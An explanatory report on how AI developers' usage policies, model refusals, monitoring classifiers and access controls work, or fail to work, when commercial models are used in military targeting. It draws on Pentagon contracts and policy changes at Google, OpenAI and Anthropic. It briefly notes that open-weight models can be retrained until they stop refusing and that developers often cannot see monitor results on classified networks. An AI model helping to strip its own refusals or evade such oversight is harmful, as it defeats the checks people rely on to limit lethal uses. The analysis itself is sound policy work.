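# What happens to AI developers' usage policies when commercial models enter military kill chains

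## Usage policies, kill chains and the routes between them

A usage policy is a developer's written rules on how customers may use its AI model. Customers promise to follow these rules when they sign a contract or take up a licence. How reliable that promise is depends on whether the developer can see how customers use the model, refuse forbidden uses, and stop them once they have begun.

Armed forces now use general-purpose models, which developers build for many tasks and sell or release to the public. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the dispute that led to the order, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September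 2025) wanted a contract term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions in its usage policy but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. In August 2026 the court ruled the designation unlawful.

Anthropic was able to argue with the Pentagon because the Pentagon wanted its agreement. A military can also use a model through a contractor's software, download one for free, or buy a hobby drone and change its software. In some of these cases, nobody asks the developer for permission.

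### The kill chain, step by step

In military usage, a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A common American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Militaries can use two kinds of AI model in this process: vision models, which detect and label objects in images, and language models, which process and generate text. Most recent language models also accept images.

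Suppose a column of vehicles is moving along a road behind a front line. Finding the column means detecting that it is there. A vision model can mark everything shaped like a vehicle in hours of drone video, while a language model searches patrol reports and intercepted messages for mentions of a convoy. Fixing means establishing what the vehicles are and exactly where they are. The vision model suggests a type for each vehicle, the language model compares the reports, and an analyst resolves the contradictions. Tracking means following the column as it moves. This is mostly done with a vision model, which can be small enough to run on the drone.

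At the targeting step, people decide whether to strike, whether the law permits it, what to hit first and with which weapon. Much of the material is text, so a language model is more useful here than anywhere else in the chain. It can draft and rank a target list and match weapons to targets for a commander to approve. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners now ask the software what to attack and with what, then have it build the kill chains.

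Engaging is the strike. A pilot steers the drone into the target, or an onboard vision model tracks the target for the last few seconds. Language models play little part in this step. In the assessment that follows, a vision model can compare images from before and after the strike and a language model can draft the report, but a person normally decides whether to strike again.

People still fill most of these places. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, count three to six people behind each strike by a small piloted drone in the war in Ukraine, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the call. They report that software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine there. The paper is inconsistent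 on full autonomy. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself, but some pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Decision support is software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. The usual American reference for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator watches it and can override it. Such a weapon can be simple. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gave Schogol, a reporter at the news site Task & Purpose, the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement.

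The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Their software may identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets and time the shot. The operator must still choose the individual targets or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too broad to count as a specific group, so a weapon sent to attack any tank of that model it comes across would be autonomous.

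Under these definitions, whether software counts as decision support or as part of an autonomous weapon depends on how it connects to the weapon. A model's ranked list of vehicles is decision support when it appears on an analyst's screen, but the same list becomes part of an autonomous weapon if a drone automatically flies at the top-ranked vehicle.

Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons. Most of them need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for machines to do much of the target selection. A developer that draws a red line at autonomous weapons, refusing to permit that use whatever the customer offers, is therefore stricter than US policy.

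The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, which include most decision support. It binds only the Pentagon, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government stresses that it is also internal policy, not statute (Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*), so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

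When the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed the policy in March, it gave January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. No newer version was publicly known by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one quietly, so the definitions to use are still those in the 2023 text.

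Opinions differ on what the update should change. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the munition. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would instead have the Pentagon set rules for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, including target development, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This would bring decision support under the directive without defining it as a weapon.

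### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers have four means of limiting what customers do, and each works only under certain conditions.

Training comes first, when developers teach models to refuse some requests. A model will refuse only if the purpose is clear from the request itself and no one else has changed the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

While the model is in use, a separate monitoring program scores each request and either flags it for staff or blocks it. Monitoring works only if the traffic passes through machines whose data the developer can read and someone has the authority to act on a flag. Either condition may fail. On Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security users, the monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see.

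Contract terms, including the usage policy, bind only a party that has agreed to them, and they are enforced only if the developer learns of a breach and is willing to sue or drop a paying customer. The fourth safeguard is control of access. With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or a host it has approved, and customers get accounts that the developer or host can close. This works only while the model runs where the developer or host can cut off access, which the cloud-only condition that Rosen lists among OpenAI's reported terms with the Pentagon is meant to ensure.

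Monitoring lets a developer see how its model is used, training lets it make the model refuse a use, and control of access lets it end one. A contract gives the developer the right to object to a use but no technical means to see, refuse or end it.

The US government has begun to act against the means by which companies could enforce limits on military use. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, or disable or degrade it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is milder, saying that a company may not do so without prior approval. A written restriction alone might still be allowed, since it stops nothing by itself, but a remote off-switch plainly would not be. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to terminate contracts with AI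 companies that wish to limit government use, but the text is somewhat narrower. It applies to companies, including subcontractors, with a repeated pattern of conduct against the policy, and agencies may grant waivers of up to a year.

### One request, four routes

An analyst wants the vehicles in a set of aerial images ranked by importance. A model can reach that analyst by four routes, and the table gives the expected answers for each. These expectations are based on how the routes work rather than on observation, so contracts, court records or captured equipment could prove them wrong.

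| Route | Can the developer see the use? | Can it refuse the use? | Can it end the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | If it hosts the model or has a right to the logs | Yes before signing; afterwards only through refusals and blocking | Yes, if it controls access |
| Contractor or cloud reseller | Seldom beyond the contractor's traffic | In part | Only by cutting off the contractor or through the host |
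| Open weights | No | Hardly | No |
| Modified consumer hardware | No | Only by turning away known buyers | No, unless the device still connects to its maker |

Under a direct contract, the analyst types the request into a system that the developer supplies. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer's monitor can score the images and wording. On a classified network, the government or a cleared cloud company runs the machines, and the developer may see nothing. Even complete logs may not reveal that the request is for a strike, because it does not mention one. A relief agency working out which stranded lorries to reach first could send the same words with similar pictures, so the model's training and the monitor provide little basis for blocking the request. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not by itself cover the request either, as long as a person reads the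 list and decides. The developer's best chance to refuse is before it signs the contract. Later, it can close the accounts if the contract allows it and the customer holds no working copy of the model.

When a contractor sits between the developer and the military, the analyst may never write a prompt. A prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the military, can build the model into a larger product in which the analyst presses a button on a map. The contractor's software then writes the prompt and displays the answer as coloured markers. The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, is a product of this general type. It is a digital map display that the US military uses in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Rosen writes that Palantir is also the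 main channel by which Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence.

On this route, an intermediary agrees to the developer's usage policy. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through partner platforms, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, those partners had agreed to the policy. To end a use, a developer may have to cut off the partner, including any harmless customers it serves. The court also mentions contractors that only used Anthropic's technology to create their products. If Claude helped write a targeting program but does not run inside it, the program contains no model that could refuse a request, and Anthropic cannot stop the program by closing an account.

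Open weights are model weights that a developer publishes for download, so that anyone can run and alter the model on their own machines. An analyst's unit can run a copy on a laptop with no network connection, where the developer never sees the requests. If the model refuses a request, a programmer can retrain it until it complies or switch to another model. The licence may forbid the use, but to enforce it the developer would have to learn of the breach and then sue the user, possibly a foreign army. The developer cannot recall the copy and can at most withhold the next version. This route is open to forces that American companies will not serve, but also to US agencies, which the White House memorandum directs to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products.

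A weapon built from modified consumer hardware may involve no analyst and no request. Someone buys a hobby drone, or a small computer board with a camera, and loads a vision model onto it, so that the model runs on a device in the field instead of in a data centre (edge deployment). The ranking is a table of scores that the builder wrote, with an air-defence launcher above a fuel truck and a fuel truck above a car. The weapon is semi-autonomous if a pilot picks from the marked vehicles, and autonomous if the drone dives at the one with the highest score. "The developer" could mean the manufacturer of the drone or the chip, or the programmers who wrote the vision software, and the builder may never have accepted a usage policy from any of them. They can refuse a buyer they know to be military, but not one who buys through a shop.

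A manufacturer could still disable such a drone through a software update if the drone connected to the manufacturer's servers. But in combat, jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, and CSIS gives this weakness as the reason for putting autonomy on board. A drone that can finish its mission without that link doesn't need a connection to the manufacturer either.

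## What the written policies said and how they changed

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published rules limiting military use of their AI and have since rewritten them. OpenAI deleted a ban in 2024, and Google deleted one in 2025. Anthropic kept its bans but reserved the right to make exceptions for governments, and in November 2026 it tightened its public wording on weapons. Since January 2026, the Pentagon's policy has been to seek AI contracts that permit any lawful use, so that the law sets the limit instead of the developer's usage policy.

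Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its usage policy online, so anyone can compare them. For Google and OpenAI, the record of the deleted wording comes from reporters who quoted the old pages or saw screenshots of them.

### Google's pledge of 2018

In 2018 Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Within days Pichai published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Project Maven continued without Google, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it.

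Google's AI principles listed weapons in a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Google also promised not to use AI to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (SecurityWeek, *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons*). But Pichai wrote in the same announcement that the company would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, so Google never barred military customers. The pledge may not have barred Maven either. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage helps with the first steps of the kill chain, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that facilitates injury "directly".

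The pledge was also a promise about Google's own conduct rather than a usage policy in the strict sense. Customers did not have to accept it as a term, so no contract bound Google to it when the company changed its position.

Google withdrew the passage on 4 February 2025 and instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", with reference to international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed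 to a post that did not mention the old promises. Google had explained why it would work with governments, but not why it dropped the ban on weapons.

Outsiders could check whether Google was following the old list, at least in clear cases, because a missile guidance system is a weapon whatever the company thinks of it. The passage that replaced it lists no use that Google will refuse. A contract for targeting software would comply as long as Google considered the human oversight appropriate. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by an American privacy group, treats the change as a broken promise, which is fair on the wording alone.

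### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 12 January, The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI had deleted "military and warfare". The new version still forbade users to cause harm or to "develop or use weapons", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*.

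Read literally, a ban on "military and warfare" covers an army's translation office as well as its target lists, because it depends on the customer and the purpose of the work. A ban on developing or using weapons depends on the activity, so it does not cover the translation office but plainly covers the strike itself, the engage step of the kill chain. It is less clear whether it covers the other steps. An officer who has a model rank vehicles for a commander is arguably using it to help fire a weapon, but one who has it search drone footage for vehicles may only want an up-to-date map. The new ban is wider than the old one in one small respect, since "weapons development" did not include use.

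OpenAI said in its changelog that it changed the policy to be clearer and to give more guidance on particular services. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, Felix would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general.

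In the other, more concrete explanation, a spokesperson said in a statement printed by Army Technology that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. The company was not sure that its old policy allowed such work. This is good evidence that the ban was too broad, because few people would object to securing widely used software just because a defence agency was involved. It also shows that a policy may not reflect what a company does, since OpenAI had begun working with a military agency while its public rules still banned military use.

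Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, put more weight on money and wrote that the narrower restriction could open up a lucrative defence market. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can gain customers by removing a badly drafted rule.

OpenAI's wording on surveillance has a similar problem. It restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may not rule out legal monitoring, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. If legal authority is enough, the rule adds little to the law for government customers, because governments can often authorise their own monitoring. OpenAI's later terms with the Pentagon are in a separate contract.

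### Anthropic's exceptions and its stricter ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June 2024, prohibited customers from using Claude to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons" or for "battlefield management applications". It listed battlefield management under surveillance, next to facial recognition and predictive policing, as an example of tracking people without their consent. It was therefore unclear whether the ban covered software that tracked only vehicles or supplies.

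The same policy let Anthropic set these bans aside. The company could sign contracts with certain governments that "tailor use restrictions" to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Anthropic alone makes that judgement, and the clause does not require it to publish the result. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), Anthropic's notice introducing the policy, covered elections, privacy and products for minors but did not mention the clause.

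Anthropic set out its early exceptions in a 2024 announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity in time for diplomacy. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons stayed in place. But the permitted work is still close to the kill chain, because analysis that shows where a brigade is gathering is useful both to diplomats and to officers looking for targets.

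Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists the company's criteria for choosing agencies. Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards there are against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to the company. The page adds domestic surveillance to the bans that still apply. It also limits the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in Anthropic's scheme for managing dangerous capabilities.

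These pages are a poor guide to what the Pentagon was allowed to do. Foreign intelligence analysis appears there only as an example of an exception. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that by February 2026 the department was using Claude for modelling and simulation as well as intelligence analysis. The exceptions page kept the ban on the design or use of weapons and did not indicate how many restrictions Anthropic would give up for the Pentagon.

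Anthropic announced the next revision in August 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) describes changes on cyberattacks, political content and law enforcement, but mentions none on military use. But at some point before November 2026, the company edited its weapons rule. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records "illegally acquire" where the 2024 version had "market, or distribute". Customers who used Claude to advertise weapons they sold legally would no longer break this particular rule.

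The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 is much more detailed. It forbids customers to develop or operate software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", to put weapons on drones or other vehicles, or to design or modify "retrofitted hardware" that delivers lethal force. The ban on battlefield management remains. It is in the rule on tracking, which now covers a person's property as well as the person, and the analysis of old data as well as live monitoring.

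An analyst who asked Claude to rank vehicles for a strike would now violate Anthropic's standard public policy by using it for targeting, and probably for battlefield management too, even if a person read the list and made the decision. That policy is therefore far stricter than the two restrictions Anthropic defended against the Pentagon. But the clause on government contracts still has its 2024 wording, and Anthropic can use it to permit the same request from a government it has chosen.

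Anthropic also added rules for hardware that Claude controls without human approval. If Claude steers an unarmed drone in a place where people may be present, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. The drone must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. A military drone designed to continue its mission under jamming would break that rule.

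Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. It says the new text draws on misuse the company observed over the past year, including in weapons development. So some people tried to use Claude for weapons work despite the earlier ban, and Anthropic saw at least some of the attempts.

Anthropic has also lowered its threshold for suspending customers. In 2024 it reserved the right to do so if it learned of a violation, but now it needs only to suspect one. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, stresses that the rules also apply to customers who get Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon. It adds that a company's customers or its own lawyers can now hold it to anything the text states explicitly. A defence contractor that builds Claude into fire-control software would struggle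 to argue that the rule was vague, though it may have an exception. However, Anthropic sees so little on Claude Gov that it may never have grounds for suspicion there.

| Company | Old text | New text | Date of change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harm to oneself or others; no use of the service to "develop or use weapons" | 10 January 2024 | Clarity, and room for national security work such as DARPA's |
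| Anthropic (government exceptions) | General bans in the usage policy | Selected agencies may carry out lawful foreign intelligence analysis | 2024 | Governments' particular needs, missions and legal authorities |
| Google | Weapons among the "AI applications we will not pursue" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | 4 February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI development |
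| Anthropic (weapons rule) | No use to "modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons" | Also no software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and no arming of drones | 12 November 2026 | Clarification, and misuse seen over the past year |

### The Pentagon's own policy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent its senior leaders a memorandum on its AI strategy. It was one of three that day, which together set out an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to ensure that AI contracts included "any lawful use" language. Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, lists this deadline in its summary, *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*. The Pentagon also wanted the newest models within 30 days of their public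 release, which leaves little time to negotiate special restrictions for each one.

The "any lawful use" term replaced an arrangement in which the developer's policy took precedence. Under Anthropic's 2024 clause, a use that the policy banned stayed off limits until Anthropic agreed to an exception. Under the new term, the Pentagon needs no exception for any use the law allows, and the developer can object only on legal grounds.

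The term also changes who settles doubtful cases. When a usage policy applies, the developer interprets its own rules and can suspend an account if it thinks the customer has broken them. When the test is lawfulness, the Pentagon's lawyers will normally decide first, often using classified facts that the developer does not have. They would apply the law of armed conflict and American statutes, neither of which contains a general ban on autonomous weapons. A developer that accepts the term without further conditions therefore gives up any red line stricter than the law. Anthropic refused to accept it without those conditions.

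A contract term does not change a model's training, however, so Claude or ChatGPT could still decline a lawful request. The customer would then have a complaint against the developer but would still lack the answer it needed. To benefit fully from the term, the Pentagon would also need versions that refuse less, or the right to alter the models.

Civilian procurement briefly moved in the same direction. On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US government agencies, published a draft clause for companies that sell AI through its purchasing schedules, in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts, contractors would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose".

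The draft would also have taken precedence over any other contract terms on AI, including commercial licences, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains. A developer's usage policy could have stayed among the contract documents, but the clause would have overridden it wherever the two conflicted. Baker Botts concluded that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies. It gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though their only agreement was the supplier's non-negotiable click-through terms.

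GSA then dropped the broad licence from the version it proposed on 17 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new version also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that GSA had narrowed the clause to protecting government data in large language models, and that it was still a proposal.

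GSA's proposal would still affect developers, because contractors would have to pass its requirements down the supply chain, including to model developers that have no contract with the government, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). But GSA dropped the general right to use models for any lawful purpose twelve days after President Trump's June memorandum told national security agencies to resist company limits. By then, military and civilian buyers were taking different approaches to those limits.

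### Pressure or better rules?

The policy changes can be read as companies giving up their principles under financial and political pressure, or as companies replacing crude bans with narrower rules that leave room for legitimate defence work. The dates and wording of the changes help to decide between these readings, but only partly.

OpenAI deleted its ban two years before the Pentagon's memorandum. Anthropic made its first exceptions in 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge eleven months before the memorandum. No government is publicly known to have demanded any of these changes. When the Pentagon made its demand in 2026, two of the three companies had already removed their broadest public bans. The demand concerned the restrictions that remained in contracts.

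So the government does not seem to have forced the companies to rewrite their public policies, though they may have anticipated what it wanted. Google changed its policy two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai had attended, and a company that hopes for defence contracts can change its policies without being ordered to. Pressure did not always weaken the rules, since Google made its 2018 pledge after employees had protested and resigned.

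The argument that the rules improved is strongest for Anthropic's 2024 exceptions. Anthropic named a permitted use, limited it to selected agencies, published its criteria and listed the bans that would stay. A defence official could read the page and know roughly where the company stood, even if the contract later set different terms. OpenAI's change is a mixed case, because the old ban did cover harmless work but the company would not explain how its replacement applied to armed forces. The argument does not fit Google's change, which replaced a list of forbidden uses with a description of the company's own procedures. Nor does it fit the "any lawful use" term, under which the developer does not replace its old rule with a narrower one of its own.

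Anthropic's revision of November 2026 made its policy stricter, which goes against the idea of a steady loosening. The company announced it in October, two months after winning in court, while the government was still pushing for fewer restrictions. But the revision has little effect on the Pentagon, because Anthropic can still write a separate contract for any government it chooses. It mainly restricts customers without such a contract, such as a start-up that writes targeting software for drones or a foreign army unit that has opened an ordinary account.

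## What the published defence contracts and partnerships say

A separate agreement between a developer and a government overrides the developer's public usage policy, so the limits that matter to the Pentagon are in contracts, most of which are secret. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of one agreement. Reporters have described some of Google's wording, and a lawsuit has made public several hundred pages of contract documents, much of it blacked out.

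### Who supplies whom

In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the contractor Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude for classified work inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's servers. A month later OpenAI and Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons, announced that they would work together on defences against drones. Most of the military's work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024).

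The Pentagon then began buying directly from the developers. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

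In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini came first. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed only on 31 August 2026, and the dispute with Anthropic ended a plan to add Claude (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon expects people to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

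Classified networks are closer to the kill chain. xAI reached a deal for them in February 2026, OpenAI on 27 February and Google in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The eight were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the eight mainly provide computing power rather than their own models. Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon why it had chosen the company (Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

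Anthropic was not among the eight. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters. He added that work on Palantir's Maven had moved "months ago" and that Maven users had since tried ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month a federal appeals court allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude under a different law from the one in the August ruling (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The exclusion also covers contractors that build Claude into the department's systems (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). No company had publicly announced a change to this line-up by early December.

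| Supplier | Known routes to the US military | What is public about the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Palantir and Amazon, 2024; direct award, 2025; excluded since March 2026 | The two restrictions it kept, from court papers |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anduril, 2024; direct award, 2025; classified networks, GenAI.mil and Maven, 2026 | Several clauses, which the company published |
| Google (Gemini) | Direct award and GenAI.mil, 2025; classified networks, 2026 | Phrases quoted in the press |
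| xAI, now part of SpaceX (Grok) | Direct award, 2025; classified networks, GenAI.mil and Maven, 2026 | One official's description |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Classified networks, 2026 | "Lawful operational use" |

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

The fullest public text is in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company posted a day after it reached the deal. It names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language it quotes is looser than these red lines.

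The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes" if the use is consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI has not said which protocols those are. An analyst who wants the system to rank vehicles for a strike has a lawful purpose, so this clause does not prohibit the request.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". Warren points out that American law does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The department's Directive 3000.09 asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a Pentagon lawyer could distinguish from human control. On that reading, the clause would not bar any weapon that has passed the directive's review. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that judgment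 over the use of force is a form of control, but then the clause would bar only what the directive already forbids, and OpenAI would gain only a contractual right to complain about a breach.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further, since a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve does not direct anything independently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Glover (2026) observes in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that this could mean holding someone accountable after a strike rather than involving them before it.

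The ban on other high-stakes decisions has the same structure. It covers only decisions that law or policy already requires a human to approve. The contract also requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This is a condition for using AI in weapons, and it would have little purpose if the contract ruled out such use.

On surveillance, the original text required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, along with several intelligence laws and a presidential order. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics immediately saw a gap in these terms. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that American authorities may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and a model can analyse such data on a huge scale.

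OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement on 2 March. The new wording bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which the Pentagon says it understands to include deliberate tracking or monitoring with purchased data. Altman conceded that the hurried deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman and Pentagon official, on how a hostile government lawyer might get around the new wording. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" in intelligence law means intercepting communications, so searching purchased records is only data analysis, and that a single search is not "tracking" because tracking implies persistence. Carson still thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, because it went beyond what the law required.

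The amendment protects Americans, so it does little for people abroad whom the military is trying to find and strike. More relevant to the kill chain, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That presumably also excludes the Pentagon agency that analyses satellite images. But the exclusion depends on who employs the analyst, so an intelligence officer on a combat commander's staff could do similar work under the existing agreement.

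### The technical controls

OpenAI's case rests on technical controls as well as contract clauses. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, argued that technical controls are often more reliable than contract terms, Glover reports. By Mulligan's account, the Pentagon told OpenAI that it could build the model as it liked and decide what it would refuse, as long as it did not use a usage policy to govern military operations. By this reasoning, the written policy matters less, and OpenAI relies on the model's refusals and its own monitoring.

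The models run only in the cloud, so OpenAI does not hand the Pentagon copies to install on drones or laptops. The company runs and updates its own monitoring programs, which it calls classifiers. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI can see some uses and refuse some, and could end access without recovering a copy.

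But none of the contract language OpenAI has quoted gives it those powers. They may be in a part of the contract that the government withheld. Biddle found that an amendment dated 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which the Pentagon blacked out entirely. The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to help government staff set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer working beside a targeting team could notice a forbidden use, but under the released text the engineer's job is to help the team, and secrecy rules may prevent the engineer from telling colleagues who lack clearances.

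OpenAI argues that its arrangement is safer than Anthropic's earlier one, which it says relied mainly on a usage policy. thezvi disputes this because Claude Gov also had trained refusals, monitoring classifiers and on-site engineers. Anthropic cannot see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, so the details of these safeguards matter. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but it has not published the contract term that lets it read its classifiers' results on a classified network.

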